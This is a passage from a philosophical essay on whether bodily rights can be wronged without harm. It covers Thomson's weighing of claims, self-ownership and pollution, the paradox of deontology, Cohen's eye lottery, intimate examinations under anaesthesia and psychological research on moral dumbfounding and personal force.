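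Another participant suggested asking all 3^^^3 people whether they would accept a speck to spare a stranger from torture. Nearly everyone would say yes, which seems to mean that we don't need to add up the specks. In the clinic, most decent strangers would likewise give up a unit of pleasure to spare the patient 10,000. The objection was that people's willingness to make a sacrifice themselves does not show that they would want everyone to make it. Each of a hundred people might accept nine hours of torture to spare one stranger ten, but few of them would want all hundred to suffer a total of 900 hours for that one stranger. This objection is right about torture, but a missed visit is such a small loss that the strangers might well agree to it even knowing how many others were doing the same.

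Everyone in this discussion assumed that the victim suffers. If the victim feels nothing and never finds out, the same problem arises with one wrongdoer instead of ten. A utilitarian who counts that wrongdoer's mild disappointment at being stopped would have to let the attack go ahead.

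## Small touches, large benefits and the weight of the right

A believer in bodily rights can reject the lone wrongdoer's claim without weighing the wrongdoer's disappointment, because the victim's right holds even when the victim feels nothing. But such a right is harder to defend when the touch is slight and the benefit is enormous. Suppose a child on a night train will die unless a doctor gets one drop of rare blood, and the only passenger who has it is too heavily sedated to wake. Almost everyone would prick the passenger's finger. Yet the pinprick is a trespass that breaks the skin and uses one person's body for another's good. The strangers in the clinic do less than that to their patient.

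In Transplant, a surgeon would also use someone's body without consent to save lives, in this case five, but most people think the surgeon must not operate. The obvious difference is that the healthy patient dies while the passenger gets a sore finger. Someone who holds that the right doesn't depend on harm has to explain why harm makes so much difference to when others may override it.

### How Thomson weighs a claim

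Thomson gave the most detailed answer in *The Realm of Rights*. Her starting point, the Tradeoff Idea, is that people may infringe a claim if and only if infringing it would be sufficiently better for those who gain than respecting it would be for the claim's holder. How much better it must be depends on how stringent the claim is. Under her Aggravation Principle, a claim is more stringent the worse its infringement would be for the holder.

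She illustrated this with a kick in the shin. She thought it permissible to kick Alfred if the kick would bruise him and save four lives. Bert, however, has a rare disease that makes any kick in the shin fatal. Thomson argued that Bert has a strong claim against the kick itself, not only against being killed, because a claim against an act is at least as stringent as the claim against what someone would do by means of it. Normally nobody has a claim against Thomson pressing her own doorbell, but if pressing it would kill Nicholas, who is wired to it, he has a very stringent claim that she not press it.

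The principle separates the pinprick from Transplant without treating either as an exception. It also led Thomson to deny that people in need have a claim to be saved. If one of the surgeon's patients had such a claim, it would be as stringent as the healthy patient's claim not to be killed, since each would otherwise die. The surgeon could then fairly toss a coin to decide between them. A patient who needed only a kidney would have a stronger claim to it than its owner, because dying is worse than living with one kidney. Thomson thought these results absurd. She still held that it would be monstrous not to throw a life preserver to a drowning child, but she saw no need to explain this by saying that the child had a right to be saved.

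Even a large gain does not always justify infringing a weak claim. If people can produce the same good without infringing any claim, they must do that instead, often by asking the holder's permission. So Thomson could say that the clinic should have asked the patient before the anaesthetic. She could not give that reply if the patient arrived unconscious after an accident.

Thomson also proposed, in her High-Threshold Thesis, that infringing a right is justified only if at least one person gains enough to justify it alone. No number of strangers gaining 1 unit each could then justify handling a patient who will lose 10,000. Her view is stricter than limited aggregation, which lets claims of similar size add up. It forbids causing one person pain to spare billions of others the same pain, or killing one person to save billions.

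Thomson suspected that people who balk at this think the victim ought to volunteer. Perhaps so, she said, but many people ought to give blood, and that does not permit anyone to take it from them. Her remark need not forbid the pinprick, because a blood drive can usually find other donors, while the child on the train has only one possible donor. Thomson did not rely on the High-Threshold Thesis in her later arguments, but she insisted that anyone who rejects it needs another explanation of why nobody may kill a person to spare billions a minor headache.

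Richard Mooney, reviewing Thomson's book in the *Michigan Law Review* in 1992, thought she might be right about killing but not about weak claims. He found it perfectly acceptable for someone to tweak his nose if that would prevent a million other nose-tweakings. The tweak is wrong under the High-Threshold Thesis, because none of the million gains more than Mooney loses. His example is persuasive, and it suggests that the ban on adding up gains across people is most plausible when the person whose claim is infringed would lose a great deal.

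### Transplant and the trolley

Transplant becomes harder for defenders of rights when killing the donor would save many more people. In *The Rights Objection*, MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell describe a version in which scientists can grow a million organs from one donor, but the procedure kills the donor. An absolutist says the doctor must still refuse. The absolutist then has to say the same if a billion lives are at stake, and apparently even if the procedure would save millions and has only a tiny chance of killing anyone. A moderate says the doctor may go ahead. The three philosophers object that the moderate must draw a line at some number of lives and can't explain why it falls there and not a little higher.

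Moderates can reply that many real differences have no exact boundary, such as the one between a hill and a mountain. Huemer's objection is harder to answer. Moderates usually hold that it can be wrong to harm one person even to benefit another more. Huemer (2009) argues in *A Paradox for Weak Deontology* that, given plausible assumptions, this implies that two acts can be wrong separately but permissible together. Suppose Ann and Ben are both in pain. One lever adds 1 unit to Ann's pain and takes 2 from Ben's, and a second adds 1 to Ben's and takes 2 from Ann's. Each pull seems to be the kind of act that moderates forbid, but pulling both levers leaves Ann and Ben each 1 unit better off.

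A moderate could reply that someone who plans to pull both levers is performing a single act, to which neither Ann nor Ben could object. That seems right if one person controls both levers, but less convincing if two strangers each control one and cannot communicate, because each would have to refuse, leaving both Ann and Ben worse off.

Thomson also had to explain a case she took from the British philosopher Philippa Foot. A runaway trolley will kill five men unless a passer-by turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one. The numbers match those in Transplant, but most people think the passer-by may turn the trolley. According to Mooney, Thomson's explanation was that all six workers would have agreed to this in advance if they had known they would draw lots for their places on the track.

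But the six people in Transplant would agree too. *The Rights Objection* points out that anyone who did not know which of the six they were would prefer a 5 in 6 chance of living to a 1 in 6 chance. Thomson suggested that real surgery may be too uncertain for such an agreement to be in everyone's interest, but Mooney thought this avoided the question. Defenders of bodily rights explain the difference another way. The passer-by would be delighted to find the side track empty, whereas the surgeon can do nothing without the healthy patient's body, so the surgeon needs a stronger justification. But the right cannot be a complete ban on using people's bodies, because the doctor on the train needs the passenger's blood just as the surgeon needs the organs.

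### Pollution and other trivial intrusions

Philosophers who base the right on self-ownership have more trouble with small touches than Thomson does, because many of them hold that the right is equally strong against every intrusion. Railton's *Locke, Stock, and Peril* (1985) applied such theories to pollution. Defenders of natural property rights had usually favoured leaving business alone, but Railton argued that their theories look very different when factories and farms send chemicals across other people's boundaries. In one of his examples, a gardener sprays lettuce with an insecticide that drifts next door and gives a neighbour a nervous disorder. Railton held that on such theories the gardener has wrongfully crossed a boundary, even if nobody could have foreseen the injury.

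In *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, Sobel (2012) imagines a pollutant from cars, planes, lawnmowers and toaster manufacturing whose only effect is to make people's skin itch once a year. If the right protects people as strongly against this itch as against the theft of a kidney, almost nobody may drive, fly or perhaps even light a fire without the consent of everyone downwind. Nozick recognized this difficulty and remarked that a society that banned all such acts would hardly be free.

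Sobel traces the problem to holding two assumptions together, that no intrusion is too small to infringe the right and that every infringement takes the same amount of good to justify. Anyone who accepts both must treat a one-in-a-trillion risk from a passing plane as a grave matter, so defenders have tried to weaken one or the other.

Peter Vallentyne, Hillel Steiner and Michael Otsuka, who combine self-ownership with an egalitarian view of natural resources, suggest that an intrusion might not violate the right if the harm is trivial, if the probability of any intrusion is very small, if nobody could reasonably have foreseen the harm, or if the benefits are enormous. In their example, someone fighting a dangerous fire accidentally sends a chip of stone a hundred yards, where it flicks a person's hand.

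In *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem*, Sobel objects that setting a minimum size for infringements would permit too much. If small risks do not count, the state could enter everyone in a lottery with a small chance of losing an organ. Many people could each expose the same person to a risk just below the limit, until that person was almost certain to be hurt, without anyone infringing a right. A limit also ignores what the risk is for. Sobel compares flying a safe plane over someone's house with playing Russian roulette on them using a gun with a vast number of chambers. The chance of death could be the same, but only the flight does any good.

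Nozick instead held that people may cross a boundary if they compensate the other person enough to leave them as well off, in that person's own view, as they would have been otherwise. This may work for a factory whose smoke makes people itch, but it fails for the clinic. If only experience counts, a patient who never finds out is already as well off as before, so the clinic would owe nothing.

Otsuka proposes that the right protects people mainly against others who intentionally use them as a means. On this view, smoke and stone chips wouldn't violate the right, but the clinic still would. Sobel replies that the right would then also fail to protect people from a developer who blows up the land next door, knowing the blast will kill them but not needing them to die.

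In *Are Self-Ownership Rights Paralyzing?*, Badhwar argues that critics have misdescribed the right of self-ownership. A right that others infringe whenever they breathe, light a stove or walk past would leave nobody free to do anything, so it could not be a right that everyone holds at once. She thinks people violate rights only if they act intentionally or negligently, or could have foreseen and avoided the intrusion. Someone blown into your house by the wind has not broken in. She also draws on Eric Mack's idea that rights must leave other people "elbow room". An English court similarly said in 1862 that neighbours have to put up with smoke from burning leaves if the burning is reasonable. Mack adds that making the same smoke out of malice is not permissible.

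This is a good answer to the pollution cases and to Landsburg's photons. People cannot live near one another without exchanging light, noise and dust, but they can easily live without handling one another's faces under anaesthetic. Badhwar's answer helps less with the pinprick, which the doctor intends, foresees and could avoid. To permit the pinprick, a defender has to say that the right is weak in that case or that the life at stake outweighs it.

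Sobel recommends treating the right as varying in strength. Perhaps an infringement that does *N* units of harm is permissible only if it does at least 20*N* units of good for others. This keeps the theory distinct from utilitarianism, which requires only more than *N*, and it allows people to borrow a tennis racket to save a life but not take a kidney. Sobel admits that no single multiplier fits every case. One high enough to forbid taking the kidney also forbids turning the trolley, unless intended harms count for more than merely foreseen ones.

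### Where the weight comes from

A utilitarian could reply that if the claim against a touch grows stronger as the touch does more harm, perhaps the claim is really about harm. To test this, we can ask how strong the claim is when the touch does no harm. Suppose a lost life counts as 1,000,000 units, a lost kidney as 100,000 and a pinprick as 5. The table compares Sobel's rule with a modified rule that adds a fixed 500 units for any deliberate touching without consent.

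| Case | Loss to the person touched | Gain to others | Gain needed: 20 × loss | Gain needed: 500 + 20 × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret touch for one stranger's pleasure | 0 | 1 | More than 0 | 500 |
| Pinprick to save a life | 5 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 600 |
| Kidney taken to save a life | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,000,500 |
| Transplant | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 20,000,000 | 20,000,500 |

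The two rules give the same answers about the pinprick, the kidney and Transplant. They differ only on the secret touch, which the first rule permits and the second forbids. The right would become more stringent as harm increases under either rule, so this pattern doesn't settle whether the right is grounded in harm. Gardner's point about promises and reliance has the same structure.

Thomson's principles seem closer to the first rule than a defender of bodily rights might wish. She measured a claim's stringency entirely by how bad infringing it would be for the holder. If a secret touch is not bad for the patient, the patient's claim has no weight, and the pleasure of a single stranger might be enough to override it. Thomson could reply that handling the patient is bad for the patient, whatever the patient feels, because she held that something can be bad for people even if they never find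 out about it or don't think it bad. But she left what is good or bad for a person to intuition, and someone who doubts that the secret touch wrongs the patient will probably also doubt that it is bad for the patient.

A fixed addition for every unwanted touch also has problems. If gains to different people add up, 501 strangers are enough to outweigh it. A fixed addition would make a secret touch on the hand as serious as the most intimate violation if neither does harm, and hardly anyone believes that. So the addition must vary with the part of the body and the meaning of the touch, as Gardner thought when he explained why rape is worse than a medical student's visit to a sleeping patient. It seems, then, that a claim's weight has at least two sources, and that the one that doesn't depend on harm can be very small.

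This fits a common reaction to the clinic. People who condemn it even when the patient will never know often call it creepy or disrespectful, but do not want long prison sentences for the strangers. A utilitarian will say that they are still partly influenced by the risk of discovery, which they have been told to ignore. The pattern in the table fits both explanations, since both predict slight disapproval when harm falls to zero.

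Sobel also asks who decides how serious an infringement is. Suppose Joe would much prefer that others infringe his rights in one way rather than another, but an objective list ranks the two in the opposite order. If others follow the list, they are deciding what matters most about a body that is supposed to belong to Joe. If they follow Joe's preferences, people who don't much mind losing some hair or having strangers touch their hands get only weak protection, although they never consented to either. A defender of bodily rights should probably give some weight to both the list and Joe's preferences. Strong preferences can make an infringement more serious, but the staff should still ask an easygoing patient for permission, because they aren't entitled to guess the answer.

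### One violation to prevent five

Harm cannot explain every refusal to allow one violation in order to prevent more. Nozick thought the clinic's staff must not let strangers handle one patient, even if the strangers will then go to a rival clinic that lets them handle five. All six patients stand to lose the same amount, so neither the Aggravation Principle nor Sobel's multiplier by itself gives the one more protection than each of the five. The paradox of deontology is the puzzle of why the staff may not allow one violation to prevent five.

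Kamm is the best-known defender of the inviolability answer, which holds that all six patients would have a lower status if morality allowed the trade. According to a review of her book *Intricate Ethics*, she holds that rights reflect this status as well as protecting people's interests. Her view fits the case of a patient who never finds out, since the patient's status does not depend on anyone noticing it.

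Consequentialists have answered that the permission would also make all six people more "saveable", since others could do more to protect them, and it is not clear why being inviolable is the greater honour. *The Coptown Case* (2015) argues that inviolability gives people no more dignity than utilitarians do by counting their welfare. Kamm's defenders need to show that people whom others may use are worth less, not just that they are less safe from some people and safer from others.

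The answer also fits small touches poorly. If a passer-by could tweak Mooney's nose to stop a million other people's noses from being tweaked, most people would not think Mooney's status was at stake. And if others may prick a sleeping passenger's finger to save a child, nobody is strictly inviolable. Kamm would have to say that inviolability comes in degrees, with people almost inviolable against killing and much less so against a touch on the hand.

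A different answer appeals to the person who acts, holding that the staff are responsible for what they do and the rival clinic for its own acts. On its own, this can look like a self-indulgent concern for keeping one's hands clean, and it does not explain why the staff may not handle one patient today to stop themselves from handling five tomorrow. Steuwer (2023), in *Constraints, you, and your victims*, defends a version that focuses on the relation between the agent and the agent's own would-be victims. This version is better placed to meet the charge of self-indulgence because it bases the reason on what the staff would do to this patient, not on their moral record.

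Chappell has recently argued that the paradox is worse than anyone had thought. The argument concerns what a bystander should hope for. An excerpt titled *The Cost of Constraints* (2021) sets up the case. Five people are each about to murder someone, and Protagonist may be able to stop them by killing a sixth person. There are four possible outcomes:

1. Five Killings: Protagonist does nothing, and the five murders go ahead.
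2. One Killing to Prevent Five: Protagonist kills the sixth person, and the five survive.
3. Failed Prevention: Protagonist kills the sixth person to save the five, but they die anyway.
4. Six Killings: Protagonist commits a murder that has nothing to do with saving anyone, and the five murders also go ahead.

Suppose Protagonist must not kill, so a decent bystander may prefer Five Killings to One Killing to Prevent Five. Let the strength of the bystander's preference against one ordinary murder be 1. Once Protagonist has killed the sixth person, the bystander should care a great deal whether the other five live, and so should prefer One Killing to Prevent Five to Failed Prevention by more than 1. Failed Prevention is no worse than Six Killings. So the bystander prefers Five Killings to Six Killings by more than 1. But the two differ by exactly one ordinary murder, so the preference should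 be exactly 1.

In *No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it*, a summary of the published argument, Chappell concludes that constraints can at most be "quiet", meaning that they give the agent a reason not to kill but give nobody else a reason to hope that the agent refrains. Chappell finds this very strange, because if the constraint protects human dignity, bystanders should care about dignity too, and a moral rule that everyone hopes other people will break seems hardly worth having. Chappell reports in *Deontologists Shouldn't Vote* that most deontologists who have commented on the argument nevertheless prefer the quiet view.

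One reader replied that quiet deontologists can still sensibly tell everyone to respect rights, because violating rights rarely does more good in practice. Chappell largely agreed, but added that quiet deontologists should then be happier with Hare's two-level utilitarianism than they usually are.

A deontologist who wants bystanders to care can instead question the step from one pair of outcomes to the next. The bystander hopes that Protagonist will not kill while Protagonist can still choose, but hopes that the five survive once that choice is over. It may be a mistake to place both hopes on a single scale of how good the finished worlds are. A drawback of this reply is that a bystander's preference between two outcomes would then depend on which choices led to them, even when everything that happens to the victims is the same.

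The argument also applies to the clinic if we replace killing with handling. Suppose a visitor learns that the staff could spare five patients across town by handling one patient here. On the quiet view, the staff must refuse, and the visitor should be sorry that they do. That is awkward for anyone who thinks the patient's right explains the wrong, since the visitor would be hoping for the staff to violate that right. The argument doesn't help the clinic in the ordinary Audience case, where no other patient is in danger and the only benefit is the strangers' pleasure.

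### The eye lottery

A rights theorist who weighs losses has so far treated the body as one of many things people can lose. G. A. Cohen, a Canadian political philosopher and critic of Nozick, used an imaginary lottery to ask whether the body is more than that. If surgeons could transplant eyes, the state could hold a lottery among people with two good eyes and make the losers each give one to someone born blind. A blind person would gain far more from one eye than a sighted person would lose by giving one up, but most people find the idea horrifying. Nozick's followers take this reaction as support for self-ownership.

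Cohen then supposed that everyone is born with empty eye sockets, and that the state implants two eyes in every baby from a bank that it owns. When an adult later loses both eyes, most people would still oppose taking a replacement from someone chosen by lottery. Since the state owns all the eyes, they cannot be objecting that the lottery takes what belongs to the person chosen. According to the libertarian site Mises Wire, Cohen concluded that we object to interference with the integrity of someone's body, and that this is a different idea from self-ownership. He could therefore support heavy taxation of income while opposing the seizure of eyes.

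A review in the Mises Review calls the argument "pitifully weak". One reply is that an eye that has been part of someone for thirty years belongs to that person and no longer to the state, regardless of the paperwork, much as a donated kidney belongs to its recipient. If so, Cohen has not removed ownership from the case. But this reply concedes a good deal to him, because it bases ownership of the eye on its place in a living body.

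A utilitarian will say that the eye lottery is horrifying because of the surgery, the fear beforehand and the disfigurement afterwards. The objection would be weaker, but would remain, if a painless device moved the eye overnight and left a perfect glass copy. Many people would still refuse that lottery but accept one that took the second of two identical pairs of spectacles, when only such spectacles could help people with a particular kind of blindness. They would do so even if each loser gave up the same amount of vision. That is some evidence that the body matters apart from welfare, though few people can imagine losing an eye as calmly as losing spectacles.

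Eyal (2009) writes in *Is the Body Special?* that left libertarians, who support redistributive taxation, and right libertarians, who oppose it, agree that the state must not redistribute body parts unless catastrophe looms. He was reviewing a book by Cécile Fabre, who disagrees and would in principle give the sick a right to some body parts that others can spare. An advantage of her position is that it is consistent. If a poor person's need justifies taking money that someone earned by months of work, it is not obvious why a dying person's need does not justify taking a pint of blood.

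Sobel's sliding scale gives roughly Fabre's answer for blood and hair and the common answer for eyes and kidneys. Someone who thinks the body is special in Cohen's sense would have to forbid taking the blood too, or at least require a stronger reason for taking it than for taking an equally valuable sum of money. The pinprick case suggests that any extra weight is not very large.

### Teaching on anaesthetised patients

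For decades, hospitals have had a practice uncomfortably similar to the Audience case. Medical students learn to perform intimate examinations by practising on patients who are unconscious before an operation, and in many hospitals nobody has specifically asked those patients for consent. In 2003 Peter Ubel and colleagues surveyed students at five medical schools in the Philadelphia area and found that about 90 per cent of those who had trained in obstetrics and gynaecology had practised on unconscious patients. Students who had completed that training thought consent less important than students who had not.

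The benefits are real and go mostly to future patients, whose doctors may find a tumour sooner. Students learn to recognise what is normal, and the patient's relaxed muscles make the examination easier. Defenders have said that nobody is harmed, since the patient feels nothing, usually never learns of the examination, and has agreed to treatment in a teaching hospital. The surgeon would often perform the same examination anyway.

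On the harm view, this defence fails mainly because patients do find out. Newspapers report the practice, and patients then wonder what happened to them and may distrust the next surgeon. This resembles Eyal's argument about trust, in which a small chance of scandal outweighs a good deal of benefit. On Thomson's view, the defence fails whether or not patients find out, because hospitals can get the same benefit without infringing anyone's claim by asking patients first.

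The evidence suggests that teaching hospitals would lose little by asking. Sara Wainberg and colleagues (2010) surveyed women at a Canadian clinic and found that 72 per cent would expect to be asked before a student examined them under anaesthetic. If asked, 62 per cent would agree, a few more would agree to a female student, and 14 per cent would refuse. At least a third of the women must therefore have expected to be asked and been willing to agree. These women evidently wanted to decide for themselves rather than to avoid the examination, as a defender of bodily autonomy would predict. But a small survey of what people say they would do can't establish how much they would mind if nobody asked.

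Regulators have moved towards requiring patients' consent. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, tells supervisors to make sure that a patient has consented before any student performs an intimate examination under anaesthetic. At least twenty American states have passed laws on the subject. In April 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services told hospitals that they must obtain informed consent before trainees carry out such examinations for teaching, as a condition of treating Medicare patients.

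The case is harder if the student cannot ask permission. Suppose an unconscious patient has a condition so rare that a student who examines it once will probably save someone's life years later. Thomson thought that a good enough chance of saving a life can justify a small infringement, even if the rescue then fails. She weighed such a chance by multiplying the benefit by the increase in its probability. The examination might meet her test if a single patient would very probably live because of it. On the High-Threshold Thesis, it would not if it only made a thousand future patients each slightly safer, which is how most teaching helps people.

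## What people's judgments show, and how far they count

Nearly every argument about the clinic relies partly on a judgment about an invented case. Thomson expected readers to agree that she may not kiss a dinner guest's neck without his consent. Gardner used readers' outrage at the pure case, in which nobody ever discovers the attack, to measure how grave the wrong is. Even Smart, who distrusted such reactions, hoped readers would agree that a deluded sadist's universe is better than an empty one. Psychologists have studied what produces such judgments, and their findings give both sides reason to worry.

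### Condemning acts that seem harmless

In the best-known study, *Moral dumbfounding* (2000), Björklund, Haidt and Murphy interviewed 30 people about offensive acts, using stories in which nobody came to harm. In one story, an adult brother and sister have consensual sex once and keep it secret. In another, a laboratory assistant cooks and eats flesh from a donated corpse that the laboratory is about to discard. When participants called an act wrong, the interviewer argued with them and pointed out that it had hurt nobody. The share who thought the siblings had done nothing wrong rose from 20 to 32 per cent over the interview. The other 68 per cent did not change their minds, and many ended up saying they couldn't explain why it was wrong but just knew it was. The researchers called this "moral dumbfounding".

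Jonathan Haidt told an interviewer (Sommers 2005) that knowing something is wrong and explaining why are completely separate processes. If so, the reasons people give for condemning the clinic may have little to do with why they condemn it. The lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding* describe a follow-up in which half the participants also did a distracting task. The distraction left more of them dumbfounded but didn't change their verdicts.

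Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that participants didn't believe the siblings' story. They asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of it were, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the claim that the siblings would keep the secret, but only 25 for the claim that their relationship would not suffer and 20 for the claim that there would be no bad consequences for them or the people close to them.

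In a second study, the researchers interviewed 28 students and repeated the argument that no harm had occurred or would occur. Of the 21 who condemned the siblings, 19 heard this argument, and none changed their verdict. But 17 withdrew at least one of their reasons, and 15 said at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. They seemed dumbfounded, yet all 21 still doubted that the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewers asked about this inconsistency, most said they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to answer as if harm were impossible.

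Some of the reasons they took back were good. Twelve of the 21 had said that the act could have harmed the siblings emotionally, which might be true even if it did not. Similarly, a utilitarian objects to drunk driving because it risks harm, even when no one is hurt.

In a third study, of 53 students, the researchers looked for people who had no reason to condemn the siblings. Fourteen students both believed the story and thought that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of them still condemned the siblings. When interviewed, one changed her verdict, another gave up the principle, and a third explained that he had only been reporting what society thinks. The fourth was the only one of the 53 students who was really dumbfounded.

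These samples were small, and all the participants were students. But the same doubt applies to the secret clinic, because someone who agrees to assume that discovery is impossible may still imagine a nurse revealing the secret. The Crooked Timber post *Counterintuitive intuitions* makes a similar complaint about a transplant example, arguing that intuition is unlikely to be a reliable guide to a case that depends on so many counterintuitive assumptions.

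Royzman and colleagues also found that 42 per cent of the 53 students thought that breaking an established moral norm for fun was inherently wrong, even when it harmed nobody. When asked for a further reason, about 71 per cent of these students mentioned bad consequences for people in general. Many people who at first sound like Thomson may therefore agree with Mill. But the question itself may have prompted these answers, since someone who thinks an act is simply wrong has no further reason to give and may mention consequences to be helpful.

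### Whether dumbfounding is real

McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, repeated the interviews and found that people admitted having no reason in 17 per cent of cases. In two later computer versions, the figures were 20 and 16 per cent. McHugh's group later criticised how Royzman and colleagues had decided who counted as dumbfounded. The group estimated that this method wrongly excluded people half the time, and that some people still counted as dumbfounded under a method with an error rate below 10 per cent.

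*Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the research to China, India, and the Middle East and North Africa. Participants read counterarguments and then chose one of three answers: the act was not wrong, it was wrong and they could give a reason, or it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. The table gives the percentage who chose the last answer.

| Story | 42 Chinese students | 181 Indian participants |
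|---|---|---|
| A man steals a drug to save his wife | 19% | 11% |
| Someone pushes a person off a bridge to stop a trolley that would kill five | 21% | 26% |
| The siblings | 17% | 18% |
| The laboratory assistant eats human flesh | 31% | 24% |

In the trolley story the push kills someone, so people who condemn it have an obvious reason. Yet a quarter of the Indian participants said they couldn't think of one. Being unable to state a reason is therefore weak evidence of not having one.

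The siblings also both agreed to what happened, which for defenders of bodily rights is the most important difference from the clinic. Someone who condemns the clinic can give the patient's lack of consent as a reason. Haidt might reply that people find this reason only after reaching their verdict, but the interviews about the siblings can't show that, since nobody in that story infringes anyone's right.

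### Seeing victims where there are none

According to Royzman and colleagues, work by Kurt Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward (2014) on supposedly harmless wrongs, such as defiling a corpse, suggests that when people see a wrong, they quickly and automatically infer that there is a harm.

This complicates Royzman's own results. Students who did not believe the claim that the siblings' relationship would survive were much more likely to condemn them, and this disbelief predicted condemnation better than disgust did. But the researchers asked students what they believed four weeks after the students had given their verdicts, so the students may have expected harm because they had already condemned the siblings, rather than the other way around.

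If people do infer harm from wrongness, philosophers may do so too. A reader who feels sure that an undiscovered visit to the clinic makes the patient's life go worse may have first decided that the visit wrongs the patient and then inferred the harm from that. The theory that people can suffer unfelt harms could still be true, but these readers' judgments would support it less.

According to a critique on the website of SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Gray and colleagues define "harm" broadly enough to include harm to groups, institutions and even spirits. On that definition, a defender of bodily rights could agree that every trespass harms someone. The finding would then give little support to a utilitarian, whose argument depends on people responding to suffering.

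### Pushing someone by hand, with a pole or with a switch

Some earlier research had suggested that people condemn a killing more if the killer touches the victim. Greene, Cushman and colleagues tested this in *Pushing Moral Buttons* (2009) with a story about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five workmen. Joe can stop it only by making another workman, who is wearing a heavy backpack, fall from a footbridge into its path. The researchers recruited about 470 people in public places in New York and Boston. Each person read one of four versions of the story and rated how acceptable Joe's act was.

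In one version Joe pushes the workman with his hands, and in another with a pole. In the other two he opens a trap door with a switch, standing either beside the workman or at a distance. People found pushing with hands and pushing with a pole about equally acceptable, and Joe's distance from the workman made no significant difference. But they found pushing with a pole less acceptable than using a switch beside the workman. Greene and colleagues concluded that what mattered was "personal force", meaning force that strikes the victim and comes directly from the agent's muscles.

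The same pattern appeared when 91 people judged a case in which a speedboat driver saves five swimmers by getting rid of a passenger, who drowns. On a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory), the average rating was 2.28 for pushing the passenger by hand, 2.33 for pushing with an oar, and 3.3 for accelerating so that the passenger fell off.

Another experiment showed that personal force matters only when it is intentional. People disapproved more when Joe shoved a man off a footbridge to clear his way to a switch than when Joe knocked him off while running past. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022) reports that personal force had an effect in every cultural group studied, but the evidence on how it combines with intention was inconclusive outside Western countries. The project covered 45 countries, according to the review *Beyond Trolleyology*.

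These results suggest that a touch seems worse when someone uses their own strength to do harm on purpose, but they do not show that people care about bodily contact in itself. The clinic's visitors use their own muscles and touch the patient deliberately, but nobody dies there, so we can't tell from the experiments how people would judge the visitors.

The finding that contact made no difference isn't a problem for defenders of bodily rights, since Joe takes control of the workman's body whether he pushes him or drops him through a trap door. But the effect of personal force should worry everyone, because the workman dies either way, for the same purpose, and whether Joe used a pole or a switch matters under hardly any moral theory. If people's judgments depend on that, they may also depend on other things that don't matter morally.

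The same research is direct evidence that people do not fully accept what a story stipulates. Greene and colleagues asked participants to suspend disbelief and excluded those who said they could not. They then asked how Joe's plan would probably turn out in real life. People who expected it to go worse than in the story judged it less acceptable, although they had agreed to assume it would work. The difference in judgments between the pole and switch cases remained after the researchers controlled for these expectations, so disbelief explained only part of the verdicts.

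### The debunking argument

Utilitarians can use such findings to explain away the judgment that the secret clinic is wrong. Handling people without their consent nearly always risks making them suffer, so children learn to recoil from it. The habit is too strong to disappear when a philosopher stipulates that this patient will never find out. People would condemn the clinic whether or not the patient had a right that did not depend on suffering, so their condemnation is not evidence of such a right. On Hare's two-level theory, people should keep the habit anyway.

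This argument doesn't require people to be thinking about risk. Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) distinguish two explanations of the emotion people feel when they read about a violent act. People may be responding to the victim's suffering, or they may be averse to features of the act itself. That aversion could easily remain without the suffering. McHugh's group also suggests that people learn to classify acts as wrong by repeatedly treating them as wrong, often without discussing why, and that this is especially common with taboos.

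People may also be judging the strangers' character more than their act. Uhlmann and Zhu found that participants struggled more often to justify condemning an offensive but harmless act than a harmful one. But they struggled much less often to justify a judgment about the person who did it. A utilitarian such as Hare can condemn the strangers' character without calling this particular visit wrong.

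The strength of the argument depends on how firmly the habit survives the stipulation. Suppose you start out thinking an independent right and mere habit are equally likely. Suppose also that people would condemn the secret clinic 95 per cent of the time if there were a right, and 90 per cent of the time from habit alone. Learning that they condemn it should then raise your confidence in the right only from 50 to about 51 per cent. But if habit alone would lead them to condemn it 30 per cent of the time, your confidence should rise to 76 per cent.

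Royzman's third study gives a rough idea of the second number. Of the 14 students who believed the story and thought that only harm makes breaking a norm wrong, 4 (29 per cent) condemned the siblings. That suggests a weaker habit than the debunking argument requires. But these students may have had unusually relaxed attitudes, and most people probably learn a stronger aversion to handling an unconscious stranger than to a story about consenting siblings.

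A better test would use the clinic case itself. Researchers could ask people how likely the patient is to find out, and see whether those who answer zero still condemn the visit. They could also compare people's judgments about handling the patient's face and handling the patient's coat. If people who are sure that nobody will find out condemn only handling the face, doubt about secrecy can't explain their judgment, though habit still could.

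### Answers to the debunking argument

The most common reply is that the argument would also undermine utilitarianism. Natural selection would have made us hate pain whether or not pain was bad, because animals that didn't mind injuries would soon have died. If a belief is worthless whenever we would have held it even if it were false, utilitarians have to give up their belief that suffering is bad.

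Utilitarians can answer that people know their own pain is bad by feeling it, and don't have to trust an instinct. This is plausible, but utilitarians also need to show that a stranger's pain matters as much as one's own and that 10,001 small pleasures outweigh one person's horror, and nobody can feel either of those things. They could add that natural selection is unlikely to have made us care equally about strangers, so the belief that strangers' pain matters equally is not a mere instinct. But equal concern for everyone does not settle whether to add people's gains together, since Taurek and Scanlon also claim to give everyone equal concern.

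Another reply is that a belief acquired by habit can still be justified. Most adults know that seven eights are fifty-six because they repeated it at school, and they recall it without thinking about why it is true. The habit is reliable because their teachers were right. Moral habits can begin the same way, and McHugh and colleagues accept that a rule people first apply deliberately can become automatic with practice. Parents who tell a child not to grab another child often say that it hurts, but also that the other child doesn't want it. If the second reason is a good one, a habit that comes from it may be tracking a right.

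Anyone who wants to debunk the aversion to being touched without permission must show that people would have learned it even if there were no right against such touching. The risk of suffering doesn't fully explain the aversion. Driving causes far more suffering than gentle touching by strangers, yet people learn to tolerate driving and to recoil from being touched in their sleep. Utilitarians can reply that driving is useful and that societies teach simple rules instead of careful estimates of risk. That is a reasonable explanation, but it is also reasonable to think that people recoil because they care about permission.

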